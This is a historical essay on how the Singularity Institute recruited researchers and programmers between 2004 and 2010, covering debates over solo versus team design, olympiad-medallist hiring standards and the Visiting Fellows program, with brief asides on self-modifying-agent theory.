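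The appeal did much better than planned. According to the Wikipedia text, a "Fellowship Challenge Grant", presumably the one Emerson had announced, raised $35,000 between July and October. That was enough to pay Yudkowsky for about a year, with little left over for a programmer. The institute therefore had no budget to hire the core team for what it considered the most important project in the world, which is presumably why Emerson spoke of volunteers.

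Some supporters thought Yudkowsky should earn his living elsewhere. In an October discussion on SL4 headed "Donate Today and Tomorrow", one member ruled out the academic route because Yudkowsky had no doctorate. Medina (2004), in *Re: SIAI: Donate Today and Tomorrow*, disagreed. He pointed out that many good journals hide the author's name from their reviewers, and that the physicist Freeman Dyson had spent his career at leading universities without a doctorate. He added that Yudkowsky could get a doctorate if he really needed one, since doctoral students receive a stipend, programmes outside the United States often have no coursework, and a few universities award the degree for work already published.

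Yudkowsky never took a doctorate, but the advice was good for an institute with one salary to pay. A stipend would have freed most of the $35,000 for a second person, and outside examiners would have read the theory the project depended on. Yudkowsky would also have met students who might have joined him. But a department might not have accepted Friendliness as a subject, and a supervisor might have steered him towards something smaller.

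### One theorist or a team

On 1 June 2004, two weeks after the bulletin, the institute announced that Michael Wilson, a British software engineer, had become an associate researcher. He was the institute's second official researcher, after Yudkowsky, and almost certainly the unnamed member of the team. The Wikipedia text counts Emerson as the institute's second full-time employee and does not call Wilson an employee, so his post was probably unpaid or part-time. In 2001, Yudkowsky had described a tightly knit group that would work out a single thought together, but in 2004 his only fellow researcher was Wilson, who was still living in Britain in September 2005.

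Wilson also doubted that a group could design an artificial general intelligence (AGI). He wrote this on "seedaiwannabees", a mailing list for people who hoped to work on such a project. Corwin copied the passage to SL4 on 7 September 2005 to get a wider audience for his reply. Besides the difficulty of dividing a mind into parts, Wilson cited his own experience. He had tried to design an AGI with other people, and said it "just doesn't work for nontrivial designs", at least while the field was so young. He would not be surprised if the first AGI came from a single architect, perhaps with a team that followed the architect's instructions and designed the supporting systems.

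The seed AI programmer page had called for a core group, but Wilson's view implied that one person was enough. If he was right, the institute already had its architect and did not need the colleagues it was advertising for.

Corwin, who seems to have worked for Voss's company, Adaptive AI, thought there was no evidence for the popular belief in the lone inventor. He could not think of one person who had produced both the new theory and the final design of anything really complicated. He gave the example of Google, where two graduate students had the original idea, but other engineers designed the computer clusters, the file system and MapReduce, the software for spreading a calculation over many machines. Those systems then shaped the company in ways the founders had not planned.

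The example is weaker than it looks, because a file system has a clear boundary. Engineers can use one without knowing how it works inside, so several groups could build Google at once. Wilson claimed that an artificial mind has no such boundaries, and the example of a search engine doesn't show whether that is true.

Corwin's other argument, which does not depend on how the software divides, was that one person is "too prone to conceptual mistakes and self induced theory blocks". People get stuck, lose interest in the dull parts or run out of ideas, even on problems within their ability. He thought several people had to do significant work on the core, though he did not want anything on the scale of a corporate research centre. This applied especially to the institute, which had one person working on the theory and believed that a mistake in the theory could be irreversible. Wilson's own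 attempts at joint design are evidence, but there were only a few, and they might have failed because nobody involved had a good enough theory to share.

Wilson returned to the subject the next month in an argument on SL4 with Richard Loosemore, whose proposal would have given far more people something useful to do. Loosemore wanted a development environment in which someone who was not an expert programmer could, within a week, build a hundred different designs for a mind, feed them the same data and compare how they behaved. Wilson replied in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* (Wilson 2005) that people cannot invent complicated designs that quickly, so the hundred designs would have to be either very simple or nearly identical. If the environment supplied ready-made parts to combine, all the hard work would move into making the parts.

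That message also contains the best surviving description of what Wilson, the second member of the team, was doing. He wrote that he had no theory of Friendliness and was not working on one, though he could "observe the SIAI steadily making progress" on the work that would lead to one. He was doing exploratory programming and had tried a fairly wide range of basic designs, each small enough to finish in a couple of months. One was a problem solver that used genetic algorithms, which improve a set of candidate solutions by varying them and keeping the best.

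Loosemore had asked when Wilson last built and tested a complete artificial general intelligence. Wilson answered that he had not done so yet but was working on it. He probably meant the small experiments, since he added that going further would take an implementation project of several years. If he meant a complete system, he was heading toward the kind of project that the institute's rule forbade. In either case, of the two, only Yudkowsky was still working on the theory that had to come first.

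### The move to Silicon Valley

By then the institute had moved from Georgia to Silicon Valley. Rice dates its departure to 2 February 2005. Emerson settled in Sunnyvale and Yudkowsky in Santa Clara. According to the Wikipedia text, the institute moved because dozens of donors and supporters lived in the area. The text does not mention the many programmers who also lived there.

The move worked well as a way to raise money. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, led an appeal that matched gifts of up to $100,000 between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, and he joined the institute's board of advisors before it ended. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a later copy of the Wikipedia article, describes a 2006 drive for $200,000. This was probably the same appeal, since the match would have doubled the first $100,000. The stated uses of the money included one more full-time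 research fellow, which would have been an improvement but far short of the core team Emerson had been looking for two years earlier.

The institute's most visible project in 2006 was a one-day conference held with Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) sent SL4 the press release and urged readers to book quickly because seats were going fast. Emerson, the institute's press contact, had organised this kind of conference before he joined, so it is not surprising that the institute did it well. Finding people who could design a mind took a different skill, which nobody had yet shown.

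The development team did not grow. In November 2005, the Wikipedia text listed the same two researchers as in June 2004 and still described writing the AI as future work. Rice's timeline records no programmer joining between 2004 and 2006 either, though this is weak evidence because the timeline also omits Wilson.

The institute appears never to have announced that the search had closed, but its plans changed. By 2007 its blog described two lines of research, according to *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program*, a later forum post that quotes it. One was experiments with existing AI systems that modify their own source code, and the other was mathematics for analysing self-improving AI. Neither was an effort to build the design that had been close to completion in 2004.

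In February 2011 the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed the institute about its plans and its need for money. According to GiveWell's notes (2011), the staff said they were "still trying to lay the basic groundwork" for a project to build a Friendly AI. The project could cost several million dollars once the groundwork and the right team were available. In 2004 Emerson had written that the institute was close enough to begin forming the team, but seven years later it was still waiting for one. Some of the difference between the two accounts may be a matter of wording, since groundwork can include money and people as well as theory.

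## From programmers to olympiad mathematicians, 2006 to 2009

In 2004 the institute was asking for software engineers who knew cognitive science. By the end of 2009 Yudkowsky was looking for medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students, and he mentioned programming only as the subject of another olympiad. His standard for recruits had always been extreme, but his idea of the work had changed. He had once seen the AI as a large program that a good team could write from a nearly finished design. Now he saw building it as an unsolved mathematical problem that he was not sure he could solve himself.

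### The decision to stop

Yudkowsky dated the start of this change to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay of September 2008, he described looking back at his AI proposals from 1997 and seeing what such a program would have done, so far as the proposals were coherent enough to do anything. He had noticed the problem of Friendly AI by 2001 but had kept going at full speed. He wrote that failure had never felt like a real possibility to him, and that he could not bring himself to say he wasn't ready to write code. In his account, people in the field respected a project that had programmers, or would at least hire them once it had money, and anybody who admitted to not knowing how to build an AI lost all standing. He now decided not to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe.

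Yudkowsky wrote this six years after the event, and the institute's documents from the years between only partly fit his account. Emerson's rule of May 2004, that nobody would start the project before the theory was complete, fits such a decision. But Emerson also reported a nearly complete design and called for programmers, and the seed AI programmer page named the language they would probably use. In 2009 Yudkowsky recalled that he had expected to start coding "in a few years", and added a "HAH!". He probably gave up rushing in 2002 but still believed he almost knew what to build.

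In July 2006 Yudkowsky wrote on the SL4 mailing list that many of his opinions had changed since *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, although he still thought the paper was a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. When a LessWrong reader asked in late 2009 whether he was updating the paper's design or starting again, he answered that it was "out the window".

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, thought Yudkowsky had the work in the wrong order. In a comment on the 2008 essay, he wrote that anybody who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected Friendliness to take longer than the first powerful AGI, so a team that began with it was unlikely to finish first. One reader replied that finishing first was pointless unless the plan led to a good outcome, though a team might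 sketch AGI designs just to learn from them. Another argued that the two jobs were one, because the only solution worth trusting would be a program with a proof of how it behaves, and that program would be the AGI.

These replies don't resolve Legg's worry about missing things, because it is hard to prove much about a program when nobody knows what kind of program it will be. The choice to do theory first also determined whom the institute could use, since a team with no design has very little for a programmer to do.

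### A program that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky knew of a central gap in the theory. In May 2006 Mikko Särelä, an SL4 member who had watched one of his talks, sent him some ideas about how an AI might change its goals. Yudkowsky replied that he had not been able to describe rigorously how a "Bayesian expected utility maximizer" would change its own source code, including the code that makes the changes.

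An expected utility maximizer is an idealised decision-maker. It gives each possible outcome *o* a number U(*o*), its utility, according to how much it wants that outcome. For each action *a* open to it, it then calculates

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

which is the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by how probable the action makes each of them. It takes the action with the highest total. "Bayesian" means that it revises the probabilities by the rules of probability theory as evidence comes in.

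This works well enough for ordinary actions such as placing a bet. But if the action is to replace the decision procedure itself, the outcome depends on what the new procedure will choose, including whether it will rewrite itself again, and what that version will choose. The calculation never ends, and Yudkowsky called this "an infinite recursion".

He was working on a simplified case, in which the program's utility function does not depend on any facts about the world. Learning something new can change how such a program acts but not its goals. He pointed out that people's goals do change in this way, because they revise their moral views as they learn facts about the world. He sketched a way to represent this, in which the program's utility function is written in a box that the program can investigate but not fully see into. He left this out of his work because he thought it had nothing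 to do with the recursion.

In a 2011 interview, Yudkowsky gave an informal argument that a program would try to keep its goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't now want people to die and can foresee what the pill would do. A program that foresees the effect of a change to its goals should reject the change for the same reason.

The argument depends on the program being able to work out what a changed version of itself would do, and Yudkowsky saw an obstacle to this in Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. The theorem applies to any proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove the sentence "if this system can prove P, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that can prove this sentence when P is "0 = 1" can therefore prove that 0 = 1, so a consistent system cannot prove in general that whatever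 it proves is true. This means that an AI that relies on proof cannot certify a successor that reasons the same way. Yudkowsky imagined such an AI examining itself, finding no grounds to trust its own proofs, and deciding to delete the whole system. He did not know how to design an AI that would avoid this.

In late 2009, LessWrong readers teased Yudkowsky about having once chosen Java. He explained that he had wanted a fast, thoroughly debugged language that could run on many processors and was "above all" not C++, and that he had expected the program to be much larger. He now thought that anybody able to write the AI at all could write the code parts in C, an old and simple language, "because AI is not a coding problem". He still expected some complicated algorithms that would have to run quickly, and an AI that could prove things about its own code, but he suspected that most of what people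 contributed to it would not be low-level code.

A smaller program also needs fewer people. The "slots for nongeniuses" in the old job description depended on having ordinary programming to hand out, and in the new view there was hardly any.

### Research by two people

Yudkowsky's main collaborator in these years was Marcello Herreshoff, a student who had competed at the national level in mathematics and computing olympiads. According to *Say Not "Complexity"*, Yudkowsky's account of their first meeting, that record was enough for a closer look, but he still had to find out whether Herreshoff could learn to think about AI. Yudkowsky asked him how an AI might discover how to solve a Rubik's Cube. Programming a solution is trivial, but Yudkowsky wanted to know how the AI would work out the puzzle's laws and invent the idea of a "macro", a sequence of turns it could reuse as a single move.

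When Herreshoff began to say that the AI would need complexity, Yudkowsky stopped him because the word did not describe any mechanism. The two later worked together for a year on AI theory. When neither could explain something, they said it happened by "magic" to remind themselves that the problem was still open. Yudkowsky had himself fallen back on the word "complexity" in 2002, and he gave this as an example of a changed opinion in the July 2006 message about his paper from that year.

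The Rubik's Cube question differed from an olympiad paper, which gives the contestant a precise problem that somebody has already solved. Yudkowsky used the olympiads to decide whom to interview and a much vaguer test to decide whom to work with.

In the 2011 interview, Yudkowsky said that Herreshoff worked with him over the summer and attended Stanford for the rest of the year. He recalled Herreshoff proving in thirty seconds a result that Yudkowsky had failed to prove in an hour. At other times, Yudkowsky would look at the last line of a complicated series of derivations by Herreshoff and say that it was wrong, and "maybe half the time" it was. Yudkowsky expected about 95 per cent of the difficulty to lie in finding a theorem that was true and worth proving, and the rest in proving it. But he suspected that he could not find the right theorems without getting better at proofs.

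When the interviewer asked why he wanted to study mathematics, he answered, "A sense of inadequacy." As a child he had been very good at mathematics for his age, but he had never trained against other gifted children, as Herreshoff had. He planned to take at least a year to make up for missing this training, which the olympiad winners he looked for already had.

The two men published very little of this research. One LessWrong participant thought they had worked on a mathematical version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that he had spent part of that summer on something related to timeless decision theory, his theory of rational choice. He would not be more specific, but promised to share further results if they were "not classified". He gave a book on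 rationality priority over writing up the mathematics he had already described.

Peter de Blanc, another of the institute's mathematical recruits, was a research fellow by February 2011 and trying to get a paper or two into a conference at Google. The institute hoped such papers would raise its prestige among academics.

### Essays as a way of finding people

From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and he moved to LessWrong when it opened in 2009. A biography on the website Global Catastrophic Risks describes his research as extending decision theory to agents that change their own source code, and his blogging as material for a book about human rationality. The two look unrelated, and readers often asked why he wrote so much about errors of judgement when he thought the world was in danger from AI.

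His answer in 2011 was that he had spent several years "beating my head against the wall trying to get other people involved" and had concluded that he would have to teach the basics first. He gave the example of a study in which researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People who do not know that their feelings are this insensitive to numbers will give to whichever charity moves them most, and basic research on AI moves almost nobody.

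He also wanted to prepare readers for the subject of Friendly AI, because he thought that people who discuss it make all the usual mistakes about AI, morality and very powerful beings at once. He hoped that two years of essays, which would take at least a month to read, could "immunize" readers against these mistakes. In 2009 he wrote that an intelligent person who read the essays from beginning to end should be able to dismiss the existing AGI projects without further help.

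In another of the 2008 essays, Yudkowsky said he hoped for a successor. He had asked Herreshoff whether he had met anybody who seemed substantially more naturally intelligent than Yudkowsky. Herreshoff named the mathematician John Conway, whom he had met at a summer camp. Yudkowsky was disappointed, partly because Conway was too old and too famous to recruit. But he thought there might be a young Conway somewhere who could learn the basics and quickly solve the problems that had held Yudkowsky up for years. A major reason for blogging, he wrote, was "the vision of some younger mind reading these words and zipping off past me". He thought he might have spent too much of his youth raising the resources to support himself, and too little on mathematics. If he stopped making progress at 40, he could at least pass those resources on.

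Yudkowsky had written the seed AI programmer page to scare most readers away, but now he was writing at far greater length to teach people enough to follow the argument. He said in 2011 that the institute had been growing faster and attracting more interesting people since he began this writing. Nobody outside the institute measured this, but it is easy to believe because the earlier method had attracted almost no one.

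The essays still reached only people who read long essays about reasoning. One reader asked in 2009 why the institute was drawing on "a predominantly amateur talent pool". Another suggested that a few high-quality technical papers would do more than a rationality book to attract one-in-a-million people. Yudkowsky rejected the academic rule that unpublished work doesn't count. He was happy for others at the institute to publish, but he thought that anybody working directly on Friendly AI should not spend time on appearances. He also thought that enough clever academics were willing to discuss a blog post.

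One participant partly supported Yudkowsky. He had posted a cryptographic design only on a mailing list and his own home page, and it had still collected more than eighty citations. But he also pointed out that he needed no outside funding, whereas Yudkowsky did. The reader who wanted papers seems to have been right about recruitment. A gifted student choosing between a doctorate and the institute would want to see the institute's mathematics, and there was almost none to see.

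### The new standard

In December 2009, Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* invited LessWrong readers to work on the institute's projects. One reader replied that the institute should recruit from places like Google, Intel, IBM and DARPA, the American military's research agency. Yudkowsky answered that these were "not nearly high-end enough". He wanted winners from the International Mathematical Olympiad and the programming olympiads, "young superstars of other types", older ones with experience, and as much variety of genius as he could fit into "a very small group". He added that nobody could write a job advertisement for the skills he needed, and that LessWrong was probably the nearest thing to one.

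He gave his reason in a sentence, but it contains several steps:

- Friendly AI is a different problem from AGI, and nobody has solved it, so nobody has learned the skills by doing the work.
- Experience in a neighbouring job, such as engineering at Google or building an AGI, is therefore weak evidence that a person could do it.
- Recruits will have to develop the skills themselves, so what counts is talent of the right kind and the speed at which they learn.
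- Great success in something difficult, especially at a young age, is proof of both.
- The group has to be very small, so every place must go to somebody exceptional, and their gifts should differ.

Yudkowsky had defended in *Above-Average AI Scientists* the view that AGI experience was worth little. He ranked the typical researcher at an AGI conference with above-average scientists, and clearly below John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, or Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. He argued that McCarthy had tried to build general intelligence in the early days because nobody knew how hard it was. Somebody of that ability would now see the difficulty and make a career in mainstream AI, which left AGI mostly to people who didn't see it.

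This may be true, but it is a problem for his own search. Yudkowsky thought Friendly AI was harder than AGI, so by the same reasoning a medallist who judged his own abilities accurately would see the difficulty and go into pure mathematics or finance. The comparison also weakens his answer about Google, because Norvig, his own example of a first-rate mind, worked there. His opinion of Google's average engineer was no reason to leave out its best ones.

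The same essay contains a better argument for medals, though Yudkowsky did not apply it to them. He described a volunteer who was eager to start on Friendly AI and could not accept that he had no hope. The man said that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry was not intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would have trouble finding anybody. Yudkowsky took this as a sign of how hard it is to distinguish levels of intelligence above one's own. He faced the same difficulty, because he was hoping to find people better than himself. An olympiad avoids it because the judges have the solutions and can check whether a contestant has found a proof.

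### The case against medals

The first person to question the standard in 2009 was a doctoral student who had met many brilliant people at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the equivalent contest for programmers. His research had taught him that quick problem-solving does not necessarily carry over to larger work. A researcher has to build up a body of results, notice analogies between theories and guess which direction will be fruitful, and contests don't test these skills. He had also met many "deeply brilliant superstars" at Google, which had far more money to recruit the same people, and he thought the institute should try to recruit some of them.

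When another participant asked how to reach both groups, the student suggested sending speakers to the training camps that countries hold before an olympiad. The student thought contestants would understand the whole problem from a half-hour talk, whereas people at Google heard so much hype that many would stop listening. Someone from the institute's side answered that introductions from former campers would work best. They knew some from the American mathematics and computing camps, but none from other countries or subjects.

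The institute kept the standard, and in June 2012 its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, set off a much longer argument about it. In *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (Muehlhauser 2012), he wrote that members of a future team should be "probably at the IMO medal-winning level", because they would have to create a lot of new mathematics. One reader asked, "What is with you guys and the math olympiad?" Another guessed that the institute had taken the idea from Paul Christiano, a silver medallist and one of its research associates. Somebody from the institute replied that people there had been "IMO fetishists" before they met him.

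Several readers repeated the doctoral student's objection. One added that contest winners have years of practice, but at artificial problems designed to be solved. Yudkowsky's own estimate that 95 per cent of the difficulty lies in finding the right theorem supports them, since olympiad examiners have already chosen the theorem and the contest measures only the other 5 per cent. The standard makes sense only if somebody else on the team, presumably Yudkowsky, chooses what to prove, which was how he and Herreshoff had worked.

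One participant asked how a team with a single philosophical thinker would catch that person's mistakes if everyone else was there for mathematics. He wanted a more even balance, and thought the institute should not build the team if it could not find a second person like Yudkowsky. Corwin had made much the same point against Wilson in 2005. Yudkowsky said that Herreshoff sometimes proved him wrong about a result, but a result is easier to check than the choice of which problem to work on.

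Other readers objected that many able people never enter olympiads. One had won a medal at an international science olympiad, but he had handed in his first-round work barely on time and not quite finished, and could easily have missed out. Muehlhauser replied that he had written "level", and that olympiad results were not the only strong predictor of elite mathematical ability. Christiano, who seems to have written one of the most careful replies, agreed that most people of that ability have no medal and that some medallists fall short of it. He considered himself a very marginal medallist. He thought the institute used the phrase to avoid saying precisely what it was measuring or what standard it required, and partly because the phrase made the institute look good.

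He argued that contests miss most of the people one wants but produce far fewer false positives than almost any other outside sign of ability, at least "until research careers begin in earnest". He had seen them used heavily to choose students for SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers. This strongly supports inviting medallists, but it is a poor reason to ask other people whether they are as good. One reader pointed out that many people who do well in contests credit luck, and advised the institute to collect the names of everybody interested and judge their ability itself.

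Coaching was another complaint. A reader who had known two IMO medallists as an undergraduate said that both had gone through early tutoring programmes and had a parent who was a mathematics professor. He believed that beyond a certain point a little training for the test outweighs a good deal of talent, and he was wary of including children whose parents had pushed them in such a team. Someone else replied that many top scorers train alone or with friends, and that websites had made this easier. Both argued from people they knew, and neither offered figures.

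When a member of the institute's side asked for any stronger predictor of raw mathematical ability, one reader answered, "Past achievement in original math research, of course." This is the most serious alternative to contest results, because the team would have to do original research. The reply was that young people rarely have such achievements. Contests give everyone the same paper, but schools and universities offer research projects unevenly, and people on graduate admissions committees had told one participant that most of the results were bad. When a result was good, nobody could easily tell how much of it came from the student and how much from a supervisor who had picked a suitable problem and guided the work.

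The first reader still objected that somebody whose best achievement is an olympiad medal is at school or has just left it, and needs another five to ten years of study before doing even basic research. The answer was "Yes. So?" In the meantime the institute could interest them in rationality and the risks from AI. That plan is reasonable for an organisation with time to spare, but it gives up the idea that a medal identifies somebody who can do the work. It also fits badly with the hurry that had led to a private team.

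Medallists in the thread gave some evidence about whether the institute could recruit people like them. One reader had warned that companies were already pursuing medallists. A gold medallist, one of only four his country had ever had, reported that in twenty years nobody had phoned or written to offer him a project that needed mathematical talent. He had hardly used his mathematics since university and thought his medal was probably no longer much of a predictor. A silver medallist from the informatics olympiad had heard from recruiters throughout his four years at university, mostly from finance firms and technology start-ups, and attributed this partly to people he had met through contests. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that a small institute willing to write letters could have reached medallists whom no one else was asking.

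A young mathematician, new to the site, doubted that everybody on the team needed to be exceptional. He wrote that new theories come from a few people with many creative ideas and a larger number who can understand those ideas and work them out in full, so the institute might do better with more average mathematicians who met its other requirements. Yudkowsky had had the same dispute with Reason in 2001, about dividing up code instead of proofs. The mathematician's case is stronger than Reason's, because a mathematician can state a lemma exactly and give it to somebody who knows nothing about the rest.

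The most radical critic thought that the institute shouldn't be looking for mathematicians at all. He argued that a Friendly AI would be an invention, and that inventors are a different type. The Wright brothers needed to know what others had tried, and their most powerful tool was a wind tunnel. When somebody offered Alan Turing and John von Neumann as counterexamples, the critic replied that neither had invented the computer. The engineer Tommy Flowers designed Colossus, the British wartime code-breaking machine, and Konrad Zuse built his Z3 in Germany, probably without having heard of Turing. An opponent cited public-key cryptography, which began as pure mathematics, and said that a team without mathematicians might fail to recognise the result it needed, but the critic thought that useful results tend to become known.

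Their real disagreement is over whether engineers could test AI as safely as the Wrights tested wings. In a wind tunnel, the Wrights could try a wing that didn't work without anybody getting hurt, and then build a better one. Yudkowsky wanted proofs because he believed that a self-improving AI might not allow such a trial, so the first version had to be right. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly enough for engineers to test and correct it has much less reason to ask a programmer about olympiads.

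## The Visiting Fellows program, 2008 to 2011

While Yudkowsky was looking for olympiad medallists, the institute also began inviting a much wider range of people to stay in Silicon Valley for a while. It gave them housing, food and a choice of projects, and hoped they would go on to do useful research, fund it, or persuade others that it mattered. The institute had not tried to bring in so many people at once since it gave up its open-source plan of 2000.

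### From summer interns to year-round visitors

A group had already come in the summer of 2008. Two people who were there mentioned it on LessWrong in December 2009, and one of them called it a "summer intern program". Both were also there for part of the next summer. But the 2008 program seems to have been a one-summer internship, and so a forerunner of the Visiting Fellows program rather than its first year. In April 2009, the institute still didn't know whether it would have a summer project that year.

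That month the institute published *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* (2009) on LessWrong. The new site had banned discussion of AI until the end of April, but the institute exempted the post because students would soon be settling their summer plans. The institute was still finding out who was interested and what they might do, though a summer project now looked likely. Anna Salamon, one of its researchers, would read the replies first.

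Applicants had to be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk. The institute also wanted any one of eight strengths, from "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" to a record of running large events or reliably getting dull work done. In a postscript, it added economics to the list and said it would give special consideration to promising young people, although it mostly hoped for older applicants who had already had real successes.

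One reader asked what had changed. He said he had never really understood the institute's short-term goals, and the last useful thing he had seen from it was coherent extrapolated volition, which was five years old. He was told there would be new projects if there was a group of interns to do them. The institute was gathering people first and then working out what they could do, whereas Goertzel in 2002 had listed the jobs he had and looked for people to fill them.

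Fifteen LessWrong readers spent the summer of 2009 in a big house in Santa Clara. In December, Salamon announced a "new and better version" of the program that would take people all year round. The following May, in *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (Salamon 2010), she wrote that the program had been running since June 2009. Both statements are probably fair, but June 2009 is the better start date. The house had visitors before the institute advertised for them, since at least one summer intern never left and another had come back as a volunteer by December.

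### The open door

Visitors stayed for between a week and three months. The institute paid for their room and food and, if they needed it, their flights, but in 2009 it offered no other stipend. The experienced people whom the April call preferred therefore had the most to give up. One reader said he would find it hard to take a month off work without a salary. A student could come for a summer at little cost, and a Swedish software developer spent five weeks of his holiday there.

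People applied by sending one email explaining why they were interested and what they could do, with some evidence. They could also suggest projects. By December, Salamon's list of useful traits had grown from eight to fourteen. She now also wanted managers, extraverts, web designers, people with legal training, and anybody who differed from the typical LessWrong reader in a way that might help them notice what the institute was missing. Yudkowsky had looked for almost the opposite on the seed AI programmer page, where he wanted readers who could fill in the rest of his argument from a hint. Salamon welcomed these differences but still required a passion for reducing existential risk.

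The best-known paragraph of her call is for people who doubted themselves. She wrote that more than one brilliant and capable person had not contacted the institute because they weren't sure they were "good enough", and that such timidity "destroys the world, by failing to save it". She told them to write anyway and "let us be the one to say 'no'".

Salamon reasoned that an extra application takes only a glance to read, while missing a capable applicant is a serious loss. On his page, Yudkowsky made the opposite estimate because he was choosing people to write the AI, and on his assumptions a single bad choice could be irreversible. Both estimates made sense for their purposes. An unsuitable visitor would take up a bed for a few weeks, and Salamon kept even the good ones away from anything risky. Her list of projects offered work on the "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI", and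 the programming skills she asked for were for software unrelated to AI.

Some readers did not see that these were different jobs. Salamon was offering a real opportunity, but not a place on a team building an AI. In the discussion under the same call, Yudkowsky was telling people that Google's engineers were not good enough for what he needed. One newcomer wrote that his main interest was creating Friendly AI, not rationality, and asked whether any online community existed just for that research. Another had an AI project planned for after his doctorate and wondered whether he could do it at the institute instead of in his father's basement.

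By May 2010 her emphasis had changed again. She first listed start-up experience and a talent for creating projects in an unstructured place, then skill at building communities and "an open heart". High analytic intelligence and "a tendency to win math competitions" came later. A reader who had taught mathematics to teenagers doubted the last item because, in his experience, pupils who were good at contests and little else often attempted only the problems they were confident of solving.

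### The argument that brought people in

Mike Blume was a doctoral student in experimental particle physics at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and one of the more highly rated writers on LessWrong. He met Salamon at a meetup she held for the site's readers while passing through the city. The next day she explained to him why existential risk mattered. He took a leave of absence, moved to Santa Clara for the summer of 2009, and was still there almost a year later. Kaj Sotala, a fellow who kept an online diary under the name xuenay, interviewed him in the spring of 2010 for *Travel diary, days 38-47*.

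As Blume remembered it, Salamon argued that with billions of lives at stake, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the outcome was like saving millions of people for certain. The arithmetic is right, since the world had nearly seven billion people and a thousandth of that is nearly seven million. But the argument depends on the one-in-a-thousand estimate, and nobody had a way to measure how much one more person in the house changed the odds.

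In May 2010, after Salamon had described the institute's work as the world's most important task, a LessWrong reader objected that it might do harm. He argued that if the institute's warnings led to rules that prevented small, early accidents with AI, people might grow complacent and allow a large one, whereas an early "AI Chernobyl" would have frightened governments into proper regulation. Someone replied that the institute could guarantee nothing, but that a good outcome would be pure luck unless someone took responsibility for it, and nobody else came close to doing so. Another person asked what sort of AI disaster would be big enough to get governments' attention without killing everyone.

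I don't think either reply settles the matter, because taking responsibility doesn't tell you which actions help. The sceptic himself suggested the more modest aim of finding out whether anyone can influence the distant future at all. Much of what the fellows did fits that aim better than the grander one.

### What the fellows did

The Swedish developer's five weeks in 2009 were fairly typical. He worked on the website for that year's Singularity Summit, a conference the institute had started in 2006, and helped with papers by Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton, who were both connected with the institute. He also worked on The Uncertain Future, a forecasting website that asks visitors how likely they think various developments are and when they expect them, then calculates what their answers imply about the arrival of human-level AI. The result could surprise people who had firm opinions on the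 individual questions. The site already existed when he arrived, and in December Salamon was still asking for help to edit and publicise it.

Her other projects that winter were research on decision theory and on anthropic inference (what people can conclude from the fact that they exist to ask the question), the LessWrong wiki, plans for a popular book, and writing and videos for the general public. She also wanted papers that would start academic discussions of AI risk, on topics such as how fast a takeoff would be, the economics of writing AI software, and what kinds of goals arise easily in a machine. Wei Dai, who wrote about decision theory on LessWrong, remarked that for years he had found hardly anybody to discuss decision theory with, and that it was now fashionable because people thought it mattered for human survival. He wondered why more people hadn't worked on it out of curiosity.

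Fellows also did routine work. In *sing faq*, an undated account on his own website, a man who spent a month as a fellow called the institute a "startup think-tank" with little money and few permanent staff. He was probably there in the summer of 2010. He helped to prepare a Singularity Summit while living near San Francisco, and the 2010 Summit took place there that August. He also taught somebody to program in C, proofread others' writing and helped with an application to the US National Science Foundation.

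His most substantial work was a rough draft of a paper on Goodhart's Law, the idea from economics that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody tries to use it as a means of control. For example, a central bank may notice that unemployment is low when inflation is high, but if it raises inflation to reduce unemployment, the pattern disappears. The draft argued that an AI faces a version of this problem, which gets worse as the AI becomes more powerful. Presumably he meant that if a program optimizes hard for a measurable proxy for its goal, the proxy will stop tracking the goal. This is close to the central difficulty of Friendly AI, and he reached it within a month while also proofreading.

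In the summer of 2009 Blume joined two other people on an economics paper. He enjoyed the modelling but decided not to specialise in papers, because one of the others, Steven Kaas, was far more productive. He had always liked computers, so he took over technical support. He set up a private copy of LessWrong where the house could discuss its projects, and a network that let people elsewhere connect to it. By the time Sotala interviewed him, he had no permanent job and was working on a friend's start-up, a website that would collect good arguments for and against popular science books. He hoped the experience would get him a steady job as a programmer, and thought the salary could pay for the food and housing of two or three full-time interns.

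That was a sensible choice for him, and the institute needed the money, but it was also short of researchers, so the result was odd. A physicist who knew enough mathematics for technical work had compared himself with one better writer and concluded that he should earn money to fund other people's visits.

Participants mostly spoke well of the program. The Swedish developer had worried that he would not be talented enough, but found that this wasn't a problem. A participant from the summer of 2009 wrote that he left understanding the field of existential risk and AI "rather than just guessing". The man who wrote the FAQ said the worst part of his month was the sourdough bread. But two of these people posted their accounts under the institute's own calls for applicants, where disappointed participants were less likely to speak up.

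The complaint in the accounts is about structure. Sotala told Blume that fellows could do basically whatever they wanted, and that several of them, including Sotala himself, had found this hard to get used to, though he had come to prefer it. That spring the house introduced a points system that showed which projects the institute thought most valuable but still let people choose their own. Blume wanted the program to become much better at making people disciplined, organised and productive. He was also describing his own difficulties, but an institute that chose people before finding them projects was bound to have this problem.

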